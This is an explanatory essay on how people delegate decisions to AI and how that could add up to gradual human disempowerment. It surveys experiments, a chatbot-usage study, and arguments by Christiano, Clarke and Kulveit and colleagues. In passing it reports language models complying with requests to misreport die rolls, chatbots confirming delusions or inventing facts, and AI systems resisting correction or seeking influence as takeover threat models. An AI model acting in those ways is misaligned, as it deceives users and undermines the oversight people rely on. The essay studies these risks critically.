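These experiments show that people don't always prefer to let a machine decide, but they don't show that people rely on machines sensibly. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) describes research in which people relied on an algorithm too much when their own knowledge was valuable and too little when it wasn't.

### Accepting wrong answers

Bail judges often override risk scores, but in other settings people follow a machine against good evidence. In a 1999 experiment on automation bias, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simple flight simulator, some with an automated aid that was usually right. Students without the aid did better. Those with it missed events that it did not flag, and followed its wrong instructions even when the other instruments, which they knew to be reliable, contradicted it.

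In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) studied something similar with a chatbot. They call it *cognitive surrender* when people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of reasoning for themselves. Using a calculator for one step of a problem doesn't count, because the person is still thinking about it.

Across three experiments, they gave 1,372 people short puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants with access to the chatbot could consult it as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation.

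In the first experiment, which had 359 participants, people without the chatbot solved 45.8 per cent of the puzzles. Those with the chatbot solved 71.0 per cent when it was right and 31.5 per cent when it was wrong. They consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed its correct answers 93 per cent of the time and its wrong answers 80 per cent. In later experiments, the pattern persisted both when people had only 30 seconds per puzzle and when they earned money for correct answers and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right.

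The figure of 80 per cent probably exaggerates how much people deferred to the chatbot. Its wrong answer was the one that already tempts people, and those without the chatbot got more than half of the puzzles wrong. Some of those who "followed" it would therefore have given the same answer unaided. The fall in correct answers from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent is a better measure of the harm.

If the chatbot was right and wrong equally often, people with access to it solved about 51 per cent of the puzzles overall, slightly more than people without it. So using a chatbot that was wrong half the time did not lower participants' overall scores, and most people would have expected a more accurate one from experience. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a more accurate system can be the best choice.

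More worryingly, people with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77 per cent on average, compared with 65 per cent for people without it, and their confidence did not fall significantly when more of the chatbot's answers were wrong. They could reject any answer, but many could not tell which ones to reject. People were more likely to follow wrong answers if they trusted AI more, and less likely if they did better on a separate reasoning test. People need some idea of when a chatbot fails to make an informed choice to rely on it, and these participants had little.

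### What people ask chatbots to decide

Laboratory puzzles are a poor guide to what people ask about their own lives. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by the AI company Anthropic, from between 12 and 19 December 2025. Anthropic ran the study on its own product. To protect users' privacy, Claude models read and rated the conversations.

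The study counts someone as disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about it are false, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Suppose a resident wants to save a local forest from developers. A chatbot could mislead her about which animals live there, pressure her into caring less about the forest, or write a public comment for her that doesn't express her view.

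A transcript rarely shows a user's values, so the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment, on a scale from none to severe. They also looked for signs that disempowerment had happened, such as a user expressing regret.

| Type | What counts as severe potential | Share of conversations with severe potential | Share with signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The chatbot confirms a delusion or makes up information | 0.076% | 0.048% |
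| Distorted value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to the chatbot | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None found |
| Distorted actions | The user leaves many decisions and actions to the chatbot | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

These rates are low, and the most common type, distorted beliefs, isn't about handing over decisions. But Sharma and colleagues calculate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with a severe potential to distort beliefs. Moderate or severe potential of any type was more common in personal matters, appearing in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5 per cent of those about health. It appeared in less than 1 per cent of conversations about software development, which made up about 40 per cent of all use.

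In the conversations with potential for distorted actions, users had usually asked for the help they received. They asked what to say to a romantic interest, received a complete message with instructions on when to send it, and came back for the next one. This is probably the best evidence in the study that people hand over decisions willingly. But some users who sent such messages regretted it immediately. One summary of about fifty cases includes the phrases "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition".

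Users' ratings show the same conflict. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was also above average when there were signs that users had actually adopted false beliefs, but below average when there were signs that they had made judgements or taken actions that went against their values. A user who believes a chatbot's false claim that their colleagues are spying on them, for example, may be grateful for the information.

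A company that trained its chatbot on such ratings could therefore make it more disempowering without meaning to. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's preference models, which predict how highly people will rate an answer and are used to help train the chatbot. On 360 prompts written to invite disempowering replies, choosing the answers this model scored highest did not much change how common such replies were. That is better than the raw ratings would suggest, but it also means that the model did little to reduce them.

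Among the rated conversations, the share with disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't say why. New versions of Claude may have contributed, but people may also have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or different people may have started to leave ratings.

### What use data leaves out

Claude's ratings are fairly rough. They came within one level of a human's rating in more than 95 per cent of test cases, but the scale has only four levels, and "moderate" would count as a match for "severe". The study also covers only one company's users, and the researchers looked at each conversation separately. If someone left their job on a chatbot's advice and later regretted it, the original conversation would not show the regret, so the researchers think their figures for actual harm are probably too low.

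Ordinary deference can also look like a loss of control in a transcript. Sharma and colleagues point out that doctors have disempowerment potential too, since patients depend on them for information and medicines. They also note that someone who has satellite navigation and can no longer navigate by the stars has lost a skill but is no less able to live by their values.

Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, propose a stricter definition of delegation. It covers only cases where someone adopts an AI's recommendation in a decision that matters, with little checking, little comparison with alternatives, or less thought of their own. They conclude there is too little evidence to tell how common this is, because most studies measure what people say they do or intend to do.

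Suppose a chatbot's log shows that a million people asked whether to accept a job offer. Some had already decided and wanted reassurance. Others also asked a partner and two friends, or ignored the answer. Researchers would have to follow these people after the conversation to find out how many let the chatbot decide. To measure lasting effects on judgement, researchers would need to follow them for months and compare them with similar people who had no chatbot, ideally after assigning access at random.

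### Delegating the dishonest part

People may also delegate to avoid responsibility for the outcome. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a standard cheating experiment. Participants rolled a die ten times in private and earned one cent for reporting a 1, two cents for a 2, and so on. Some reported the rolls themselves. Others had to let a program report for them and instructed it in one of three ways.

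| Who reported, and how participants gave instructions | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| The participant reported the rolls | 95% |
| A program followed explicit rules for each number | About 75% |
| A program learned from an example data set that the participant chose | About 50% |
| A program followed a dial running from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | About 15% |

The dial let people get dishonest reports without stating a lie. People who had to write out a rule such as "if the roll is 2, report 6" cheated much less. So the method of handing over a decision, which a designer usually chooses, can change what people ask for.

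In a second experiment, participants could choose whether to delegate. About half did, whichever method they were offered, although the researchers had expected more people to delegate when the method made cheating easier to deny. The dial did change what people asked the program to do.

The team also had people write instructions in ordinary language for a human or a language model. When the instructions called for full cheating, human agents complied in about 25 to 40 per cent of cases, although refusing cost them money. The models complied in about 60 to 95 per cent, depending on the task. The four models are now old, and an explicit ban on misreporting greatly reduced their cheating. Still, delegating to software removes a person who might object, and that matters much more in a tax office than in an experiment with stakes of a few cents.

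After doing the task themselves and delegating it to both people and machines, 74 per cent of participants said they would rather do it themselves next time, even though it was dull and the stakes were tiny.

### Habits people would like to break

Most tests for habit come from social media, which researchers have had longer to study than AI. For *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song ran an experiment in 2020 with about 2,000 American adults. Participants who were temporarily paid to use their phones less continued to use them less after the payments stopped, which suggests that use is partly a habit. Others could set limits on their own future screen time, and this reduced their use substantially. This suggests that some of them had been spending more time on their phones than they wanted.

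The researchers used a model of habit and self-control to estimate that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of social media use. The estimate depends on the model, but the limits themselves are simple and persuasive evidence. The estimate also implies that more than two-thirds of the use has other causes, so the study gives little support to the view that people scroll only because they can't stop.

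The 31 per cent figure shouldn't be applied to chatbots, because people open a feed for entertainment but often open a chatbot to finish something, and they may be pleased to finish sooner. The method would transfer well, though. Researchers could let students or office workers block a chatbot for certain tasks in advance and count how many did.

### Products that users would pay to remove

A person with perfect self-control can still use something they wish did not exist. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) showed this in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, through experiments with more than 1,000 American college students. The students put a price on giving up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. Some would later receive a real offer based on their answers, so all of them had a reason to answer truthfully.

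| Situation | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| Only I leave | Would need $55 | Would need $47 |
| I leave after the other participants at my university have been asked to | Would need $39 | Would need $37 |
| All participants at my university leave, including me | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

These averages are consistent with each other. Suppose a student's well-being, measured in dollars, is 0 if nobody uses the app, −15 if she uses it along with everyone else, and −60 if everyone else uses it and she doesn't. Leaving alone would cut her off from her friends and lower her well-being from −15 to −60, so she would need to be paid 45 dollars to do it. But she would pay 15 dollars for everyone to leave, because that would raise her well-being from −15 to 0.

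The $55 alone does not show that TikTok makes its users better off. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) call the situation a *product market trap* and compare it to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does what is best for them and everyone ends up worse off. Fear of missing out was the most common reason users gave for staying on a platform they wished did not exist. *Product market traps in social media* reports that it was the main reason for 76 per cent of such users on Instagram and 40 per cent on TikTok.

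The students did not reject technology in general. Only 5 per cent said they would prefer a world without map apps, which people can skip without being left out of anything.

These results may not generalise far, because only about half of the students who began the surveys agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and those who did may have been unusually tired of social media. The answers for TikTok are also hard to reconcile. About 60 per cent of its users would have paid for their campus to leave it for four weeks, but only 33 per cent said they would prefer to live in a world without it, perhaps because many wanted only a break.

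Some of the same researchers have since found a similar pattern with AI. In *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025) asked parents of teenagers how much they would pay for a three-month subscription to a leading chatbot, worth $60, for their child's education. Parents offered over 60 per cent more when 80 per cent of other teenagers in their state used AI than when 20 per cent did. In follow-up experiments, hearing that more teenagers used AI did not improve parents' opinion of its quality, so they probably offered more because they feared their own child would fall behind.

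The researchers also told some parents about a study in which students did worse in mathematics after relying on a chatbot. These parents became much more pessimistic about AI's effect on skills, but they offered just as much for the subscription. The share who would prefer a world in which no students used AI rose from 44 to 57 per cent.

These parents knew about the risk and chose to buy anyway, so in a narrow sense they made an informed choice. Many of them would also have welcomed a rule to stop everyone, themselves included. A company that counted subscriptions would see only willing customers. (The parents were also choosing for somebody else, since their children would bear any loss of skill.)

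Surveys of the wider public suggest a similar mixture of use and unease. In Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 55 per cent of American adults and 57 per cent of AI experts said they wanted more control over the use of AI in their own lives. In another Pew survey that year, about three-quarters of Americans were willing to let AI help them with everyday activities at least a little. People can want both help and control, as the experiments with adjustable forecasts showed. But people can easily tell a pollster that they want more control, and their answers don't show what they would give up to get it.

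### The case for delegating

Defenders of delegation can reasonably say that critics mistake a benefit for a problem. People have limited time, and someone who lets software plan a route or compare insurance policies can spend the afternoon on something they care about more. Choosing which decisions to make personally is also a way of controlling one's life.

Software can also give people expertise they could not otherwise get. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno mention people who have no access to professional help or can't afford it. A tenant who can't pay a lawyer may have to choose between a chatbot's advice on an eviction notice and no advice at all, so it would be unfair to judge the chatbot's advice against a good lawyer's.

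Delegation can also improve decisions. Shaw and Nave's participants solved many more puzzles when the chatbot was right, and most bail judges who overrode an algorithm did worse than it would have. On this view, algorithm aversion is the more harmful mistake, because it leads people to reject good advice after seeing a few errors. Using a chatbot can even help people learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, randomly allowed some undergraduates to use AI while they studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay about it. Those students scored higher on a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, and a smaller advantage remained a week later.

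### Whether people can take a decision back

The strongest reply is that delegation has all of these benefits but can gradually remove what people would need to reverse it, namely the skill to do the task and a reason to want to do it.

The advantage that Contractor and Reyes found lasted for students who used the AI as a tutor, but faded for those who had it write for them. Sungu, Ge and colleagues (2024) found greater harm in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, the study that Bursztyn and colleagues described to parents. In this experiment with nearly a thousand high-school mathematics students, those with an ordinary chatbot did much better in practice sessions, but when they lost access, they scored 17 per cent lower on tests than students who had never had it. A version designed to give hints instead of answers largely avoided the problem.

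Experts can lose skills too. Shaw and Nave cite a 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, who looked at doctors in Poland using AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one growth in about 28 per cent of colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found at least one in about 22 per cent of the colonoscopies they did without it. The researchers compared two periods and did not assign the AI at random, so other changes could explain some of the fall.

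Losing a skill also weakens the motive to take the task back. Suppose a doctor spots 80 per cent of growths unaided and the software spots 85 per cent. She might reasonably work without it to stay in practice, even though she would miss 5 more growths in every 100. If after three years of relying on the software she spots only 70 per cent unaided, working without it would mean missing 15 more in every 100, and her patients would have good reason to object. She makes an informed choice each time, but her earlier choices have made the later ones much easier to predict.

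This argument is plausible, but so far it rests on a few studies of particular skills. How serious the loss of a skill is depends on how long it would take to rebuild and whether anyone else still has it. A driver who forgets the way across town can relearn it in a week, but a hospital that has trained no one to read scans without AI may need years to rebuild that skill.

The mathematics experiment suggests that much of the loss is avoidable, since the two chatbots differed only in how they helped. But students don't usually choose which version their school buys, and many might prefer the one that gives the answers.

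## How separate delegations could add up to a loss of control

A hospital that can no longer read scans without AI can still send them to one that can. But if every hospital in the country has come to depend on AI, each for good reasons, there is nowhere left to send them, though none of them chose that outcome. Some writers think people could lose control over whole societies in the same way, through steps that may mostly be sensible individually but combine into a result nobody chose.

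### Christiano's slow catastrophe

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano begins by distinguishing easily measured goals from those that are hard to measure. A campaign can learn by trial and error how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, because it can count how many people like Bob are persuaded. Trial and error is much less useful for helping Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants. Machine learning can try far more strategies than people can, so it adds to the advantage that measurable goals already have.

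Suppose a city judges its police by the number of reported burglaries. The number falls if there are fewer burglaries, or if the reporting form becomes so tedious that victims give up. Software rewarded for lowering the number is rewarded equally for either. Officials would probably notice and start surveying victims instead, and Christiano expects such repairs to work for a while. But as the systems become more complicated, people will need AI to find the flaws, and that AI will be pursuing some measurable goal too. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about incomplete objectives concerns one machine, whereas Christiano imagines the same problem in companies, police forces and legislatures at once.

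People might never agree that anything had gone wrong, because for some time they really would be getting richer. A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. In the end, human reasoning would have too little influence to change society's course. (The second part of the essay concerns AI systems that seek influence for themselves, which is closer to a sudden takeover.)

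One commenter worried that such a vivid story would make readers forget the other ways AI could go wrong. Another thought it hid the role of force, since by then the armies would be automated as well. Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, found a more basic gap: the story hardly explains why people couldn't recover. Clarke suggests five reasons:

1. **Collective action.** A police chief who gives up cheap but biased prediction software may see reported crime rise, and lose the job.
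2. **Regulatory capture.** Those who profit from the systems resist new rules. Facebook spent $17 million on lobbying the US government in 2019.
3. **Ambiguity.** Most of the figures are improving, so honest people disagree about whether there is a problem.
4. **Dependency.** Society can no longer function without the systems.
5. **Opposition.** The AI systems themselves resist correction.

The first three could delay a remedy for a long time, but only the last two explain why the loss would be permanent. Clarke compares this with the British colonisation of New Zealand. Each Māori chief needed guns because the others had them, and trade with the British made people better off at first. Later the British turned to manipulation, confiscation and war. Software without goals of its own would not take that last step, so if the loss of control is purely gradual, dependency has to be the main reason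 it is permanent.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah agreed that dependency and opposition matter most, but questioned the policing example. He said people might reasonably choose a biased algorithm with less crime over biased officers with more crime. Clarke accepted this, and added that people should also consider how hard the algorithm would be to remove later.

### Institutions that stop needing people

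Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give the most detailed version of the argument. It has six claims:

1. Economies, governments and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep these systems responsive partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and shopping, and partly because the systems can't run without human work and thought.
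3. If the systems come to need people less, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where the systems already reward harmful results, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Trouble in one system makes trouble in the others worse.
6. If they all drift far enough, people will be unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive.

The second claim is central to the argument. Kulveit and colleagues call people's deliberate influence *explicit* alignment, and the influence they have because institutions need their work and cooperation *implicit* alignment. Suppose a government wants to crush a dock strike. The dockers can vote against it at the next election, which is explicit influence. Until then, the government still needs people to unload the ships and police who are willing to make arrests, which is implicit influence. If machines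 can do both jobs, the dockers have only their votes left. Implicit alignment is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

People earn money by working and spend it on what they want, which gives companies a reason to supply it. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of American GDP, and pay for labour has stayed near 60 per cent of GDP for over a century. If AI did most of the work, wages would shrink, and so would people's influence over what companies produce. Firms have reason to switch to AI because their rivals are doing it, they can copy a trained model for the price of the computing power, and human employees come with payroll taxes and labour laws. Students and employers may also stop investing in skills that AI seems likely to take over, which would speed up the switch. In the paper's simple model, wages rise at first and collapse before automation is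 complete. If that is right, several years of rising pay would be weak evidence against the theory.

The argument about culture relies on an analogy with evolution. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so a belief that ruined its followers tended to disappear. AI systems could write, select and pass on ideas without people, which would remove this limit. The paper's early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. News stories and posts about Sydney became training data for later models, and some models from other companies can adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting. Kulveit and colleagues admit that Sydney did little actual harm. The example shows that a pattern can spread from model to model, but it doesn't show that people are losing their culture. This seems to be the least developed part of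 the case.

States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. This gives even dictators a reason to educate people and to avoid provoking them too far, because soldiers can refuse to fire and officials can refuse to process paperwork. Automated welfare systems that made fraud findings without an official's review were a small early example of losing the check that officials provide.

Kulveit and colleagues compare an AI-funded government to a *rentier state*, one funded mainly by income such as oil revenue. Such a state has less need to bargain with taxpayers and can buy the loyalty of its army and elite. Oil income doesn't affect every country this way. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. If AI revenue works like oil revenue, its effect may depend as much on a country's institutions when the money arrives as on the money itself.

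### How the losses could reinforce each other

These systems might correct each other, as when a government regulates an industry, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between systems can also do harm. The tobacco industry, for example, used its money for decades to shape both law and public opinion. The incentives to replace people also affect every system, so there may be none left that can correct the others.

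Solving one problem can also make another worse. Suppose AI does most paid work, and the government taxes it to give everyone a monthly income. This would solve poverty, but the government would rely much less on taxes from citizens' work, so it would have less reason to avoid angering them. Citizens would also depend on the government for their income, which would make opposing it riskier.

*Position* (2026) proposes taxing the tokens (short pieces of text) that AI models process. It uses the rentier comparison to argue that governments should pass the tax soon, before they lose their reasons to care about citizens. That may be good advice on timing, but a state that depended on token taxes would itself be a rentier state. The tax would have to come with some protection for citizens' power over how the government spends the revenue.

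Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of loss.

| System | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People are well off but direct a shrinking share of economic activity | AI businesses outbid people for land and energy, and some necessities become unaffordable |
| Culture | Human art thrives in a niche, while AI makes or selects most of what people see | People no longer understand or benefit from most culture, and some of it manipulates them |
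| State | Elections continue, but politicians rely on AI to draft and interpret the law | Citizens live under rules they can't understand and a government they can't resist |

The situation in the left-hand column might be pleasant to live in. It could look like success by ordinary measures such as GDP or the crime rate, which is one reason people might not object until the situation in the right-hand column was close. But it isn't clear that the first must lead to the second. A rich minority with little influence can remain rich for a long time if others respect its property.

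Kulveit and colleagues argue that there is a substantial risk of this outcome, but they don't claim it is inevitable or give a probability or date. They write that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to stop gradual disempowerment, but that people can still intervene. Andrew Critch, a researcher whom they quote, estimated in 2024 that there is a 50 per cent chance that humanity will gradually cede control to general AI and die out as a result. That is one person's judgement, and the six claims don't imply any such number.

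### Measures and remedies

Kulveit and colleagues first want to measure the problem. In the economy, they suggest tracking AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, the fraction of major company decisions made mostly by AI, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. In culture, researchers could measure how much widely read or watched material people still create. For the state, they could track the complexity of new laws and AI's role in courts, policy and security forces.

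The next group of remedies limits AI's influence. Laws could require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict AI systems from owning assets, and tax AI revenue to pay for human participation. Kulveit and colleagues expect these limits to work only temporarily, because the more money a limit costs companies, the more they gain by evading it. If only some countries adopt the limits, the countries where people have the least say may end up with the most powerful economies.

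Other remedies would strengthen people's influence through faster democratic procedures, laws and AI outputs that people can understand, and better forecasting. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest AI delegates to represent people's interests. These would have to be far better than the digital twins that leaned towards the same answers whoever they represented. They also call for research on how to keep a whole society of people and AI systems serving human interests, but concede that nobody yet has a convincing picture of such a society.

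### Two lenders and a rule

Sensible choices can add up to a bad result. Suppose two lenders each use AI to assess loans and employ people to review its decisions. Review is slow and expensive, so a lender that drops it can take customers from one that doesn't. The table gives each lender's profit in millions.

| | B keeps review | B drops review |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps review** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
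| **A drops review** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B keeps its reviewers, A earns 4 by dropping its own and 3 by keeping them. If B drops its reviewers, A earns 2 by dropping its own and 1 by keeping them. A therefore earns more by dropping review whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both drop it and earn 2 each, although they would have earned 3 each if both had kept it. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one that keeps some students on TikTok.

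Now suppose a regulator fines any lender 2 for dropping review. If B keeps review, A earns 3 by keeping it too and 2 by dropping it, down from 4. If B drops review, A earns 1 by keeping it and 0 by dropping it, down from 2. The fine makes keeping review the better choice for A whatever B does, even though neither lender has become more responsible and the technology is the same.

With these profits, the fine works only if the regulator catches more than half of offenders. If it catches one in four, the expected fine is 0.5, and dropping review still pays 3.5 against 3, or 1.5 against 1. The regulator also has to be able to tell whether a review is real, because a lender could appear to comply by employing one person to approve everything unread. And if lender B operates from a country without the rule, lender A again faces the payoffs in the first table.

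The two lenders might also keep their reviewers without a regulator. They will compete again next year, so each may fear that dropping its reviewers would set off a race that leaves both worse off. This restraint is harder to maintain with fifty lenders, since any one of them can hope that the others won't react.

### Evidence of pressure in practice

Anthropic cited this problem when it dropped a safety commitment on 24 February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that, under a policy published in September 2023, the company would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to "a collective action problem" and argues that if one developer paused and the rest carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would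 set the pace". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation.

This is very close to the lenders' problem. Anthropic kept some commitments that apply only when it can be confident its competitors are doing the same. A lender that wanted to earn 3 and was afraid of earning 1 would offer that kind of commitment.

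This evidence is limited because the policy states that the situation it describes had not yet arisen. Anthropic was preparing for pressure to break a pause, and had not tried one and been forced to abandon it. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also gave other reasons, including tests that couldn't determine whether a model had crossed a threshold and a political climate hostile to regulation. A company competing to build AI also has an interest in describing its choices as forced. Finally, the decision was about how cautiously to build AI, not whether to let AI make decisions.

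The same history is some evidence that restraint can spread. Within months of the first policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones, and California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require companies to publish safety frameworks. Those laws matter because a company can easily rewrite a voluntary policy. Anthropic issued three more versions of its policy between February and the end of May 2026.

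Oversight can also loosen by design. Suppose a state lets an AI prescribe acne cream without a doctor's visit. At first a physician approves every prescription. After 100 patients, the physician reviews prescriptions only once they have been issued, and after 500 patients, only a sample of them.

A supporter of the takeover claim could see this as the gradual surrender of a medical decision, but a careful employer treats a new doctor the same way. Whether the early stages can justify the later ones depends partly on the drug. If doctors found no serious errors in 500 cases, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 0.6 per cent (roughly 3 divided by 500), which may be acceptable for acne cream but would be alarming for heart drugs. The scheme would still be delegation, because the state could end it or bring back full review, but reversing it would become harder if clinics stopped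 employing people who could review the cases.

Evidence from ordinary workplaces is broader but less dramatic. *Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026) describes a study of generative AI at more than twenty companies in health care, retail, finance and manufacturing. According to MIT Sloan, the researchers interviewed executives, managers and staff between 2023 and 2025. Where companies used the tools, people did less of the work themselves and spent more time supervising it. For example, some customer service staff went from talking to customers to overseeing a chatbot that talked to them.

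Armstrong and Shah compare this to what happened to pilots and machinists decades ago. They found no consistent effect on the skills that jobs required, because some tools reduced the need for expertise and others increased it. Companies used the same kind of technology in very different ways, and employees often had a good deal of freedom too. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that competition forces everyone to respond in the same way. But most of their interviews predate the AI agents that can now finish long tasks alone, and a company may have more choice in a technology's first years than later.

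Moving people into supervision preserves control only if they can supervise effectively. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports an experiment in which 36 people oversaw AI agents. They ran tests and inspected the results, but often failed to produce the evidence that would have revealed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied a lot. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites similar habits among experienced programmers, who may treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do. A company could therefore truthfully report that it has a person in charge of every process while its actual control declines.

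Sharma and colleagues suggest how chatbot use might contribute to gradual disempowerment. Before people compete with independent AI systems, they will probably compete with other people who use AI. People who let AI make most of the judgements could win jobs if they work faster, even when the results reflect their own values less well. Nobody has yet shown that this is happening across an economy.

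### Slow adoption and retained control

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute the idea that people will lose control to AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, and expect its large economic effects to take decades. A new method can spread among researchers in weeks, but a hospital that adopts it has to change its procedures, train its staff, satisfy regulators and work out who is liable. Factories took about forty years to benefit fully from electricity, because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to remain in control and to spend a growing share of their work specifying, monitoring and limiting what AI does.

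Their prediction about work fits the MIT study well. Their prediction of slow adoption looks weaker, because about half of American workers reported using AI in January 2026, little more than three years after ChatGPT appeared. But asking a chatbot to tidy up an email is very different from letting it run a warehouse, so we can't tell from this figure how fast companies are handing over decisions. Although slow adoption would give people more time to notice and respond, it wouldn't refute Kulveit and colleagues, since their scenario doesn't require a sudden jump in AI's abilities.

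The disagreement about control is more important. Narayanan and Kapoor think that businesses have strong reasons to keep AI under control, because failures are expensive. Self-driving cars are evidence for their view. California suspended the permits of the robotaxi company Cruise in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and Cruise's owner, General Motors, later stopped funding the service.

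The example of the two lenders shows when this reply works. Suppose mistakes that reviewers would have caught cost a lender 1.5 in bad loans and lawsuits. Dropping review then pays 2.5 or 0.5, less than the 3 or 1 from keeping it, so both lenders keep review without a regulator's involvement. But a lender bears only part of the cost of its mistakes. If the AI wrongly rejects a good customer, most of the loss falls on the customer, who may never find out. Review also saves less as the AI improves. Once the AI makes too few mistakes to justify paying reviewers, a lender that cares only about profit will let them go, and it may not consider whether anyone will be able to do the job in ten years.

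### Owners, voters and opposition

One could also object that AI that follows instructions can't take control from the people giving them. Shareholders could instruct a company's AI to treat workers well, and voters could elect a government that required it. On this view, the real danger is that a few people will own the AI, which is an old political problem.

Kulveit and colleagues answer that every system could obey its instructions while people lost influence overall. An owner who tells the AI to put something ahead of profit will tend to lose ground to one who doesn't. Ownership may not last either. They cite an essay by Beren Millidge, who points out that England's landowners began the industrial revolution with most of the wealth and still lost power to factory owners. (The factory owners were also people, so the example shows that capital can fail to protect a particular group, which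 is less than Kulveit and colleagues need.)

The objection is stronger for voters than for owners. One owner can't change the table that the two lenders face, but a legislature can, as long as it still represents citizens and its officials can still check what companies do. Kulveit and colleagues' argument is strongest if the legislature loses that ability before using it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that people might keep control of what they care about without directly controlling AI, just as passengers who can't fly a plane can still choose where to go and expect to arrive. But passengers rely on airlines, inspectors and courts that still answer to them, and the dispute is about whether institutions like these will keep answering to people.

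Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in the gradual scenarios every feedback makes the problem worse and society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. History suggests that people would instead organise, strike, pass laws and fight over what was happening. He cites the historian Alex Roland's image of technology as opening a door that people decide whether to go through. Jedlička expects the prospect of very advanced AI to cause upheaval before the technology itself does, and calls this a "social singularity".

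Jedlička fairly criticizes the scenario for containing so little conflict. It is less fair to suggest that Kulveit and colleagues overlook resistance, since they ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and explain why companies might use their growing wealth to stop them. Opposition could also fail or lead to a worse outcome. Still, Jedlička's point makes any single forecast less believable, because events could change course or reverse at many stages.

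### No baseline, and what experts expect

A loss of control is hard to detect when nobody has measured how much control people had to begin with. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that they have no outside standard for judging how well an economy or a state serves people. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that control could shrink too gradually for anyone to notice in time, and calls for a formal definition of gradual disempowerment.

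Without a baseline for people's overall influence, nobody can show whether AI has reduced it. This also makes the hypothesis too easy to defend, since its supporters can interpret hardship as a loss of influence and say that prosperity is hiding one. They could fix this by saying in advance what they expect. For example, if labour's share of American GDP stayed near 60 per cent for twenty years while AI spread through the economy, that would count heavily against the economic part of the argument. A sharp fall would support it, though the money might have gone to human shareholders.

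Surveys of experts give some idea of how seriously specialists take the risk, though they can't replace such measurements. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, questioned 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025, showing them each other's anonymous answers between rounds. One of the 24 risks in the survey was "loss of human agency and autonomy", which covers people delegating key decisions to AI as well as AI decisions that reduce human control. Of the 272 experts, 127 claimed expertise in this risk.

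Experts expected five risks other than loss of agency to be the most severe by 2030: dangerous AI capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. But even if governments and companies took practical, affordable precautions, experts gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. Loss of agency was not among the five that stayed above 10 per cent, so their estimate for it lies between 5 and 10 per cent.

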